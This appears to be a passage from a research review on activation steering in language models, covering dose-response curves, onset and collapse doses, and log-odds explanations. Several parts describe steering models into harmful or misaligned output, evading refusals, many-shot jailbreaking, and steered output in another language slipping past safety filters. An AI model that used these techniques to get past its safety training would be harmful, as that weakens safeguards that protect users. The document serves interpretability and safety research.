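Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters with vectors for emotions such as calm, hostile and desperate. The doses were 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 times the length of the activation. These are much smaller than Louapre's doses, but Jeong applied them at every layer, so they accumulate. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a dose of 0.02 would total 0.24 times the activation's length if that length did not grow from layer to layer.

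Jeong marks three points on each curve: a flip point, where the behaviour changes, which corresponds to the onset dose; a "sweet spot"; and a collapse point. The clearest example is GPT-2 steered from aggressive text towards calm. Doubling the dose from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger, as measured by a separate emotion classifier, from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised the probability of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. Almost the whole effect arrived within this doubling, whereas a straight line would need a ninefold increase in dose.

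This is the steepest rise in any of the studies discussed here, but it comes from one scenario. Jeong had the models always choose the most probable token, so a prompt yields only one text at each dose. If that text switches from angry to cheerful between two doses, the classifier's score will jump even if the underlying probabilities changed gradually. The activation measurements also placed the change at 0.02, but Jeong tested no doses between 0.01 and 0.02 to show how sudden it was.

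At the upper end of the range, Jeong compared the perplexity of the text at the lowest and highest doses, as measured by another language model:

| Model | Perplexity at dose 0.005 | Perplexity at dose 0.05 | Jeong's verdict on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Coherent |
| Gemma-2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Coherent |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Incoherent |
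| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Incoherent |

The collapse dose differs between models even in relative units. The number of layers does not explain the difference, since Gemma-2 2B has almost as many layers as Llama-3.2 3B. The table also shows that perplexity is an unreliable sign of collapse. Text that repeats one word is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. Jeong counts Gemma-2 as coherent and Gemma-3 as repetitive, yet perplexity fell further in Gemma-2, so the verdicts must come from reading the text.

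At doses of 0.03 and above, the Qwen2.5 models began to produce Chinese. The words fit the target emotion but were not translations of its name. Steering towards hostility produced a word for "invade", steering towards happiness a phrase meaning "finally arrived", and steering towards desperation a word for "searched". This output is outside the working range if the goal is a happy English reply, but within it if the text only has to express the emotion. Jeong points out that safety filters written for one language could miss such output. The finding covers a single model family and few emotions, and Jeong treats the differences between the family's base and instruction-tuned versions as preliminary.

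### Curves that rise and then fall

Bas and Novak ran the broadest sweep by type of behaviour, steering Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including pirate talk, personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of famous scientists. As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, the average trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate value and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. For a minority of behaviours, mostly those involving formatting and style, trait scores kept rising at higher coefficients. The sweep could have missed a flat region below 1, the smallest coefficient tested.

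Averages over so many behaviours hide differences in where the peak lies. In the coefficient sweep, personas and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked at lower scores and declined at smaller coefficients. But in the same paper's comparison of steering with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and personas only 67.1. Because the two rankings conflict, the upside-down U is a safer conclusion than any ordering of the behaviours. Impersonating public figures scored lowest in both tests.

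The falling side of such a curve is easy to misread. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) report data that explain the fall in one case. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's, and added the average difference to the original model as a steering vector. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests and counted an answer only if a judge found it both harmful and reasonably coherent (above 50 on a scale of 100).

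| Dose | Answers both harmful and coherent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% (1 of 313) |
| 2.5 | 37.38% (117 of 313) |
| 3 | 12.78% (40 of 313) |
| 5 | 0% |

At a dose of 1 the model was coherent and safe, with an average coherence of 94. At a dose of 5 average coherence fell to 4.3, and only 4 of the 313 answers passed the coherence test. Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting the zero effect at this dose as a return to safe behaviour. The best dose was 2.5, and raising it to 3 removed two thirds of the effect.

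Bas and Novak hoped to predict from the vector itself how well steering would work. They expected behaviours to be easier to steer when their positive and negative examples lay further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, however, the correlation between separation and average trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero, so separation did not help to choose a dose. It isn't entirely clear what they correlated, because they describe the separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores.

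The number of examples used to build the vector made more difference. For a vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving at higher ones and collapsed later. Bas and Novak conclude that vectors built from more data still work under stronger steering. They also found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrinks as examples are added, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the shift. If the vector keeps that raw length, the same coefficient changes the activations less, so the peak and the collapse move to higher coefficients even though they occur at the same relative dose.

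### Onset doses for hundreds of latents

Khan and colleagues applied their onset criterion, a 10-point rise in refusals, to hundreds of SAE latents individually. Some latents did not meet the criterion even at the highest dose tested, 20. They may have an onset above 20 or none at all. Statisticians call such values right-censored.

| Model and layer | Latents tested | Latents with no onset up to dose 20 | Median onset of the others |
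|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | 3 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | 3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | 3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | 5 |

The medians exclude the censored latents, so they make steering look easier than it was, especially at layer 36 of the 9B model. Khan and colleagues inspected the answers at that layer and found that strong steering in the opposite direction sharply reduced refusals. So the censored latents did affect behaviour, even though no positive dose in the grid raised refusals far enough.

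At layer 20 of the 2B model, the onsets clustered between doses of 2 and 5. Of the 88 latents that had one, 23 reached it at a dose of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10, and none reached it at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This fits a flat region at low doses, but it also fits a slow climb that stays below 10 points. With a larger SAE at the same layer, the latents that raised refusals more at a dose of 1 tended to have lower onsets (a rank correlation of −0.339 over 89 latents), which favours the slow climb. If a dose of 1 had no effect, the small changes measured there would have been noise and could not have predicted the onsets. A few latents that had already reached their onset at 1 might account for some of the correlation.

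Whether a latent has an onset depends as much on the criterion as on the latent. Using the same curves, Khan and colleagues found no onset for 3% of the latents in the larger SAE when they lowered the required rise in refusals to 5 points, and for 30% when they raised it to 20 points.

The geometry of an SAE gave some indication of the onset dose in advance, unlike the separation that Bas and Novak examined. Latents whose directions have many close neighbours in the SAE tended to have lower onsets. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, but only about −0.2 in Llama. The geometry helped to rank latents by onset dose but did not predict the dose itself.

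The units of these onsets are less certain than they appear in the table. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the text collapsed at so many doses that Khan and colleagues excluded the layer from their main analysis. They attribute this to longer activations, about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22, which they say made the same coefficients push 2.5 times as hard. But the formula in their paper adds α times the latent's direction, so a longer activation would make the push relatively weaker. Their explanation works only if the software also multiplied the dose by the activation's length, so it is unsafe to compare onsets across layers.

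### Nearly straight lines

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, report curves with no visible threshold. They built vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns that psychology's moral foundations theory treats as basic. They then steered 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters as these filled in a moral questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the rating rose almost linearly with the dose.

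In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the case described in detail, a fitted line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the response (R² ≥ 0.90) for all five concerns, and for more than 97% for care, fairness and sanctity. The slopes were very unequal. One unit of α raised the care rating by 0.239 and the authority rating by only 0.041.

Several choices in the experiment made straight-line results more likely. Yu and colleagues used relative doses of 0, ±0.05, ±0.10 and ±0.20 and stopped there because larger doses began to lower exam scores, so the curves could not show a collapse. Instead of having the models write answers, the researchers computed the average rating from the probabilities of the five possible ratings, which can register a shift too small to change the chosen answer. They also tried every layer and, for each concern, kept the one with the steepest slope among those with an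 R² of at least 0.90. The figure of 68 out of 70 therefore means that nearly every model had some layer that responded in a straight line, which is a weaker claim than saying that most layers did.

An R² of 0.90 over seven doses also allows a small flat region around zero. If a rating stayed constant between relative doses of −0.05 and 0.05 and changed linearly beyond them, a line fitted at the seven doses would have an R² of 0.93 and pass the test. If the flat region extended to 0.10 on either side, R² would drop to 0.76 and the curve would fail. Three concerns had an R² above 0.97, which rules out even the smaller flat region, so at least some responses to steering begin to grow almost as soon as the dose moves away from zero.

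### What the measure, the grid and the filter contribute

The curves conflict less than their shapes suggest, because each study tests a different range of doses and uses a different kind of score.

| Study | Doses | Response | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Relative dose up to 0.20 in either direction | Average rating computed from probabilities | Nearly straight |
| Louapre | Relative dose 0 to about 0.9 | Judge's grade of 0, 1 or 2 | Flat, then steep, then falling |
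| Jeong (GPT-2) | Relative dose 0.005 to 0.05 at every layer | Classifier's reading of one text | Abrupt change between two doses |
| Khan and colleagues | Coefficient 0 to 20 | Share of replies with refusal phrases | Less than a 10-point rise at low doses, then onset |
| Bas and Novak | Coefficient 1 to 20 | Judge's score from 0 to 100 | Rising, then falling |
| Cao and colleagues | Coefficient 1 to 5 | Share of answers both harmful and coherent | Near zero, then steep, then falling |

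The first two rows both include results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its questionnaire ratings changed linearly up to a relative dose of 0.20, while Louapre's concept score stayed at zero until about 0.33. These results don't contradict each other, because the linear range ends before the steep part of Louapre's curve begins. Below 0.20, however, the ratings were already shifting while the concept score stayed flat. The difference in measure may not fully explain this, since the concepts, vectors and steered positions also differed.

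Louapre's own examples suggest that the coarse grading is part of the reason. At a dose of 8, the answer never mentioned the tower, but its business ideas seemed faintly inspired by French food and culture. Louapre also found the judge harsh and literal, since it sometimes gave no credit for mentions of Paris or of a large metal structure. The scale has only three grades, so a faint influence is scored as zero.

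Two measures of steering can disagree within one experiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations how demanding a question was, on a six-step scale used by teachers that runs from remembering to creating. They then steered a model towards "creating". The level that the classifier detected kept rising with the dose, while the text passed through onset, working range and collapse. The text barely changed at a dose of 1, contained more explanation at 3, and repeated words at 5 ("important important to interpret interpret"). The steady rise in the classifier's output was close to guaranteed, because the researchers had just added the steering vector to the activations it was reading. The evidence about the text is a handful of examples from one model.

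The spacing of the doses limits what these curves can show about steepness. In Jeong's sweep, a gradual change and an abrupt one between 0.01 and 0.02 would produce the same two measurements. Khan and colleagues tested nothing between 5 and 10 or between 10 and 20, so if a latent's working range fell entirely within one of those gaps, their results would show no effect at one dose and gibberish at the next, with no onset recorded.

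The curve also depends on how researchers treat incoherent answers. Cao and colleagues counted them as failures, which pulls the curve down as the text collapses. Khan and colleagues removed them before computing the refusal rate. Their filter caught replies that had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were assigned very low probability by the unsteered model. At layer 20 it discarded about 24% of the data. Suppose that 60 out of 100 answers are gibberish and 30 of the other 40 show the trait. The first method gives 30% and the second gives 75%. The same answers can therefore produce a curve that falls under the first method but keeps rising under the second.

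Filtering also doesn't correct a scorer that misclassifies damaged text. Khan and colleagues compared their keyword search with an independent judge. The two agreed on 60% of replies at a dose of 10 but only 50% at a dose of 20, because the search found no refusal phrases in repetitive output and counted it as compliance. At high doses, the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was still refusing.

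Some researchers choose the dose by its effect on the output instead of fixing it in advance. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets the dose for each latent so that first attempts at an answer average 30 points out of 100. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at equal coherence. A search repeatedly halves the range of possible coefficients until the text reaches a chosen coherence score, and the researchers then estimate how strongly the trait appears at that level. This removes the arbitrary units of α and makes the loss of coherence under each method explicit. The search assumes that coherence only falls as the dose rises, as it did on average for Bas and Novak. It also yields only one point per method, so it cannot show whether the trait appeared gradually or all at once as the dose rose.

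## Why a smooth effect can look like a threshold

When researchers count steered replies, the curve tends to stay flat and then climb steeply. When Yu and colleagues instead computed questionnaire ratings from probabilities, the ratings rose almost linearly. One explanation for both results is that steering shifts the log-odds of a behaviour by the same amount for every unit of dose. Measured probabilities and reply counts would then stay flat at first and rise steeply later, even though nothing in the network has a threshold.

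### From log-odds to probability

The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at a probability of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. When a model chooses between two tokens, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum:

log(p₁ / p₂) = z₁ − z₂

If this difference starts at L₀ and steering adds k to it per unit of dose, then

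log-odds = L₀ + kα  p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L₀ + kα)))

The first formula is a straight line and the second is the logistic curve. Take a behaviour that starts at log-odds of −7 and gains 1 per unit of dose:

| Dose | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.1% |
| 3 | −4 | 2% |
| 5 | −2 | 12% |
| 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 88% |
| 11 | 4 | 98% |

Each unit of dose multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The first unit raises the probability from 0.09% to 0.25%, a change too small to notice in a few hundred replies. The seventh raises it from 27% to 50%.

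By the usual measure, this curve is steeper than the detection curve of the mice that Dalgleish and colleagues trained. The dose that gives 90% of the effect is 1.9 times the dose that gives 10%, compared with 2.6 times for the mice. This ratio does not depend on k, because a larger k shrinks both doses by the same factor. It depends only on how rare the behaviour was before steering, and is 3.2 for a behaviour that starts at log-odds of −4 and 1.4 for one that starts at −12. A very steep curve may therefore mean only that the unsteered model almost never showed the behaviour.

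Small samples make the flat part of the curve look even flatter. At a dose of 3, there is a 40% chance that none of 50 replies shows the behaviour. Khan and colleagues looked for a 10-point rise on a grid of doses that included 3 and 5. They would have recorded an onset dose of 5 for this curve, which is also the median they found in Llama 3.1 8B.

The starting point L₀ also depends on the prompt. If one prompt starts 3 log-odds units below another, it needs 3 more units of dose to reach the same probability. This may partly explain why Louapre's model described itself as a metal structure when asked who it was, at a dose that had no obvious effect on its business ideas.

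The way the software picks tokens can also make a smooth effect look like a threshold. If it always picks the most probable token, as in Jeong's experiments, the choice between two tokens switches completely when their log-odds cross 0.

### The effect of length

Most scorers ask whether the concept appears anywhere in a reply, and a reply has many tokens. If a concept word has probability p at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n steps is

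P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a reply of 200 tokens, this gives:

| Probability per step | Log-odds per step | Chance of appearing at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 18% |
| 1% | −4.6 | 87% |

The concept goes from almost never appearing in the output to almost always appearing, even though its probability at any one step never exceeds 1%. If each unit of dose adds one unit of log-odds, the whole change takes 4.6 units of dose. Longer outputs also make the curve steeper. Raising the probability of a mention from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 log-odds units for a single token, but raising the probability of at least one mention in 200 tokens by the same amount takes an increase of only 3.1 units at each token.

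The onset dose therefore depends on reply length. If replies are cut from 200 tokens to 20, the probability at each step must be about ten times higher to give the same result, an increase of 2.3 log-odds units. Two laboratories that use the same model and vector but cut replies off at different lengths will find different onset doses.

Real steps are not independent. A question about Paris has many natural places to mention the Eiffel Tower and a question about tax law has few, so a curve averaged over both will be less steep than the formula implies. Repetition can have the opposite effect, because a model that has mentioned the tower once is likely to mention it again. This doesn't change the chance of a first mention, but it raises any score that depends on how prominent the concept is.

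### A model simple enough to solve

These examples assume that log-odds rise in a straight line, and whether they do is a separate question. At the steered layer itself, a straight line can be a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, computes the log-odds of a concept as w·h + β. Adding α times the probe's own direction, scaled to length 1, raises the result by exactly α‖w‖. *RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on such probes, uses this to calculate the dose for each input:

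α = (target log-odds − current log-odds) / ‖w‖

If the probe's output is −3, ‖w‖ is 0.5 and the target is 90%, or log-odds of 2.2, the dose is 10.4. This dose guarantees only the probe's output at that layer. The rest of the network then converts the changed activation into words.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how steering affects the words produced by a model simple enough for exact proofs. The model has no attention or stacked layers. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and the logits are a matrix W times h. They assume that concepts are non-overlapping groups of tokens, all the same size, that each context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. They also assume that the trained model's probabilities match the data perfectly. They acknowledge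 that the restrictions on concepts and contexts are unrealistic, since real contexts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of tokens.

The steering vector is the usual mean difference, here between positive contexts that belong to the target concept and negative contexts that don't. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. Because the logits are linear in h, steering with dose α adds αM(z) to the logit of every token, and the new probabilities are

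p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The log-odds between any two tokens change in an exactly straight line, with the difference between their M values as the slope.

The probability of a single token usually does not keep rising, though. Its slope is

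dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights every token by its current probability. As the dose rises, tokens with high M gain probability, so the average rises too. A token gains while its own M is above the average and loses once the average has overtaken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "horrifying" has M = 2, "bad" has M = 1 and all other tokens have M = 0:

| Dose | "horrifying" | "bad" | All others |
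|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The probability of "bad" peaks at a dose of about 3.4 and then declines, even though the word belongs to the target concept. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising as the dose increases, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every other token has exactly one peak, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it. The useful range of doses lies between these two groups of peaks, where the target concept is gaining probability but the probability has not yet concentrated on a few words. Where the peaks fall depends on the context, so no single dose is best for every prompt.

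Adding up all the tokens of the target concept gives a curve that only rises. If F is their total probability, then

log(F / (1 − F)) = r + ν(α)

where r is the starting log-odds and ν(α) is zero without steering. The slope of ν is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Plotted as a probability, F follows an S-shape, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues write with the function tanh, a rescaled logistic curve. It need not be a perfect logistic, since the slope can change with the dose. In the invented example, it grows from about 1.1 to 2 as "horrifying" displaces "bad" within the concept. But it can never exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary, which rules out a jump.

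The probability of another concept falls steadily if all its tokens have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary. If its tokens include neither the highest nor the lowest M, its probability goes to zero at very large doses in either direction. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.) Park, Choe and Veitch had predicted in 2024 that concepts outside the target would keep a constant probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the two analyses disagree because they make different assumptions about the model. In practice, a concept's probability may well stay constant if the concept is unrelated to the steering vector, but it will not if the two overlap.

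A third theorem concerns damage, measured as the increase in cross-entropy on the training data. Near a dose of zero,

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model would produce, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model sits at the bottom of its loss curve, where the ground is level in every direction. Doubling a small dose therefore quadruples the damage, while the shift in log-odds only doubles. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always makes the model worse overall. This depends on the assumption of perfect training. For a model that is not quite at the bottom in the direction of v, a very small push one way would lower the loss.

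Both shapes had already appeared in experiments. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte et al., 2024) reported that the probability of a concept followed a tanh curve and that the loss grew with α². The theory explains both results, but the α² growth holds only for small doses.

### Very large doses and normalisation

In the solvable model, a very large dose leaves only the tokens with the highest M, whatever the prompt. Real transformers reach a similar state by a different route. Because each part of a layer rescales its input, what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however hard one steers. The steering vector itself travels on through the residual stream at full length, αv. At a large enough dose it outweighs everything else, and the final rescaling then removes the length and leaves the direction of v. Taimeskhanov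 and colleagues prove that the logits approach

LN(v) · Wᵀ

where LN is the rescaling and W holds the stored vectors for the vocabulary. The prompt has dropped out of this formula. Once the output no longer depends on the input, more steering cannot make it much worse, so the loss levels off instead of growing with α² forever. The proof requires that the vector be added at every position of the prompt.

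This explains why the output collapses into the same few words at one end of the dose-response curve, without assuming a switch inside the network. The output approaches that limit gradually.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then checked these results on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They steered each model towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and medicine.

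Taimeskhanov and colleagues also tracked the eight most probable next tokens at α = 200. The probabilities of most of these tokens rose, peaked and fell, while a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. Many of the tokens were plainly related to the concept, such as "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. In a February 2026 talk on the work, co-author Damien Garreau showed examples from GPT-2 steered at layer 5, Gemma 3 1B at layer 14 and Qwen 3 8B at layer 23, all towards evil. The pattern also held when the researchers rescaled the vector, steered only the last token, or built the vector from just 10 texts of each kind. The loss had the predicted shape in every model, with a U around zero and a plateau on both sides.

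The S-shape fit less well for whole concepts, where Taimeskhanov and colleagues call it "partially verified (more often true than false)". Easy concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than hard ones such as lying. Steering in early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted words unrelated to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. At some doses the most probable token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the text degenerated before the concept dominated it.

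Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the first rise came mostly from the judge model rather than the steered model, because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. When the researchers gave the judge examples of what should not count, most of the early rise disappeared.

In the solvable model, the tokens with the highest M win at large doses. In real models, this was true when the researchers steered the last layer, but not in general when they steered a middle one, because the layers after it change which tokens benefit. An S-shaped curve therefore does not prove that the solvable model's mechanism produced it. Ignition would also produce an S-shaped average, so one has to look at the log-odds themselves to distinguish the two mechanisms.

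### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for the log-odds and test it by varying the prompt as well as the dose. They start from a known effect, in which a model eventually adopts a behaviour it normally avoids if the prompt contains many examples of it. The change comes rather suddenly as examples accumulate. Attackers can use this to get past a model's safety training, which is called many-shot jailbreaking.

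Bigelow and colleagues describe both methods in terms of Bayes' rule. Let c be a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and x the examples in the prompt. Then

log-odds of c after x = log-odds of c before x + log( p(x | c) / p(x | not c) )

The first term on the right is the prior, or how strongly the model leans towards the persona before it has read anything. The second is the evidence. Examples add evidence, and steering, they argue, changes the prior, because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt says. An ideal reasoner would gain equally from each example, but earlier work found that language models gain less from each additional one. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples, N. With α for the dose and s for the rate at which returns diminish, their formula is

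log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−s)

Here b is the starting log-odds without examples, a is the effect of one unit of dose, and γ is the strength of the evidence.

The dose and the examples contribute separate terms that simply add, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The log-odds cross zero at

N* = ( −(aα + b) / γ )^(1/(1−s))

With a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and s = 0.5 (again invented numbers), the model needs 36 examples without steering before the persona becomes more likely than not. It needs 16 at a dose of 1 and 4 at a dose of 2. A prompt with 16 examples gives the persona a probability of 12% without steering, 50% at a dose of 1 and 88% at a dose of 2. On a map with dose on one axis and number of examples on the other, this looks like two regions with a narrow border between them, even though the log-odds change smoothly across it. Bigelow and colleagues warn that behaviour near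 the border can change suddenly and dramatically.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model was given 1,000 statements and had to answer yes or no to whether it would say them. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half. They used prompts with 0 to 128 examples and 33 doses between −10 and 10, and read the probabilities of the two answers from the logits. They fitted the formula's constants to the results at some of the doses and predicted the results at the others.

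| Test | Correlation of predictions with results |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 |
| Traits the model already leans towards, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Sentiment labels with their meanings swapped | 0.96 |

The formula also predicted the crossing point N*, with correlations of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. These correlations are strong for a formula with four constants per dataset, and they support the claim that the effects of dose and examples add, which a theory of steering alone would not predict.

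These fits are weaker evidence against jumps. When a map has one region near 0 and another near 1, any model that puts the border in the right place will correlate highly with it, whether the change at the border is gradual or abrupt. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, and they note that the formula describes averages better than raw data. If each prompt jumped at its own dose, the average could still be a smooth curve.

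The formula also holds for only part of the dose range. The S-shape held between −3 and 3 for the first three personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside these ranges, the probability of a matching answer drifted to 50%, even after a long list of examples. This would happen if the output no longer depended on the question. For example, a model that answered "yes" to everything would match the persona on exactly half of the statements.

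### Where the straight line ends

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted log-odds against dose, including doses at which the relationship is no longer linear. For each question, they prepared two complete answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, and took the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. This measure needs no sampling and no judge. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with material on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark.

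Around zero, the log-odds changed roughly in a straight line with dose, then the trend bent, and the curves flattened out at large doses in either direction. A low-dose threshold would instead have made the curves flat around zero. Xu and colleagues found the same three-part shape when they changed the model's weights by training and scaled that change up and down, so it isn't specific to adding a vector.

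To explain the bend, they suppose that normal activations occupy a thin region of the space and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. They multiply the linear part of the log-odds by a factor D, which is at most 1 and shrinks as steering pushes the activation out of the region:

log-odds = (aα + c) · D(α) + b  D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the dose at which the steered activation lies closest to the normal region, L sets how far the dose can go before the decay matters, and p sets how fast the decay then is. At large doses, αD(α) behaves like α^(1−2p). The log-odds level off if p = ½. If p is larger, they fall back towards b, so raising the dose further loses part of the effect.

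This formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most of the settings Xu and colleagues tested. For vectors made from a difference of means, R² was between 0.95 and 0.99. However, α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative doses, so the formula has nine adjustable constants, which could fit most smooth curves with a bend on each side. The fits describe the shape well, but they don't establish that leaving a region of normal activations causes it. The straight middle part is better supported because it is visible in the measurements without fitting a formula.

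### A tipping point in GPT-2

*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports "tipping points where small intervention strengths flip model behavior" in GPT-2 Small. Its measurements are a good example of how smooth log-odds can produce an apparent threshold.

Each prompt described a user's situation and offered two replies, a reassuring one labelled A and an unsupportive one labelled B. It ended with "I choose (", so the model had to continue with a letter. Ismail and colleagues added a reassurance vector at an early layer and varied α in small steps. At several later layers, they measured the logit of A minus the logit of B using the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's residual stream into token scores as if it came from the final layer.

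The logit difference rose smoothly with α. A random vector and one at right angles to the steering vector had almost no effect, so the direction mattered. The tipping point is where the logit difference crossed zero, at α ≈ 0. GPT-2 therefore gave the two letters nearly equal logits before any steering, and a very small dose in either direction was enough to put one ahead. If a model had started with a much higher logit for B, its tipping point would have been at a larger dose on an equally straight line. Ismail and colleagues first noticed the flip in the token ranks, which can only change in steps.

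The vector may not represent reassurance at all. Ismail and colleagues built it from pairs of prompts that ended in "I choose (A)" and "I choose (B)", and the reassuring reply was always A. The vector therefore includes the difference between the letters. Tan and colleagues removed this difference from their own vectors by shuffling the answers between A and B.

The effect also weakened with depth. After an injection at the first layer, the line was steep at layer 1 and shallow by layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the model encodes reassurance early and dilutes it later. They also found that the probabilities at layer 11 hardly changed with the dose, and took this as a sign that the text stayed fluent. But it could equally mean that little of the steering reached the output. They looked only at the next token, so the experiment doesn't show how steering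 affects a whole reply.

### What smooth log-odds leave unexplained

The log-odds account explains why counts of replies stay near zero and then climb, why rare behaviours seem to have sharper thresholds, and why examples in the prompt can substitute for a larger dose. But it takes the slope as given, so when steering has no effect, the formula fits with a slope of zero without explaining why. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers and did almost nothing in the rest, and that it had no clear effect on the small model phi-4-mini. They don't know whether that model represents the concepts nonlinearly, doesn't represent them at all, or was steered with poor vectors.

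The choice of vector can also matter in a way the account does not predict. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or angry the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the activations, but adding a probe's direction at a single layer did not change the ratings effectively. The researchers report that later layers corrected for it. Steering seven layers at once overcame the correction, whereas a difference-of-means vector worked at a single layer.

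So a vector can move a probe's log-odds by exactly the intended amount, as *RAPTOR* calculates, and still have little effect on the answer. The conversion to probabilities can't be the cause, because it happens after the correction. It also can't explain activation plateaus, in which a small push barely changes the activations of later layers, because those activations come before the final softmax. If there is a real threshold at low doses, it has to come from the layers between the push and the output.

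## Why small pushes are damped inside the network

Activation plateaus are regions around a model's normal activations where small pushes have little effect on later layers. They could make the start of a steering curve truly flat. Researchers have measured plateaus in many models since 2024, but mostly with pushes that differ from ordinary steering. The "flat" part of their curves also slopes gently when they measure the effect in the activations themselves.

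### Rotating an activation

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, gave an early account of plateaus in GPT-2 Small. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run the model on ten tokens of web text and record the residual vector a at the last position, early in the network.
2. Choose a second vector, such as the activation from an unrelated text or a random vector with similar statistics.
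3. Turn a towards the second vector by an angle θ without changing its length.
4. Put the turned vector back and let the remaining layers run.
5. Compare the last layer's activation and the next-token probabilities with those of the ordinary run.

The turned vector is

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

where u has length 1, is at right angles to a, and points towards the second vector. Keeping the length fixed isolates the effect of direction.

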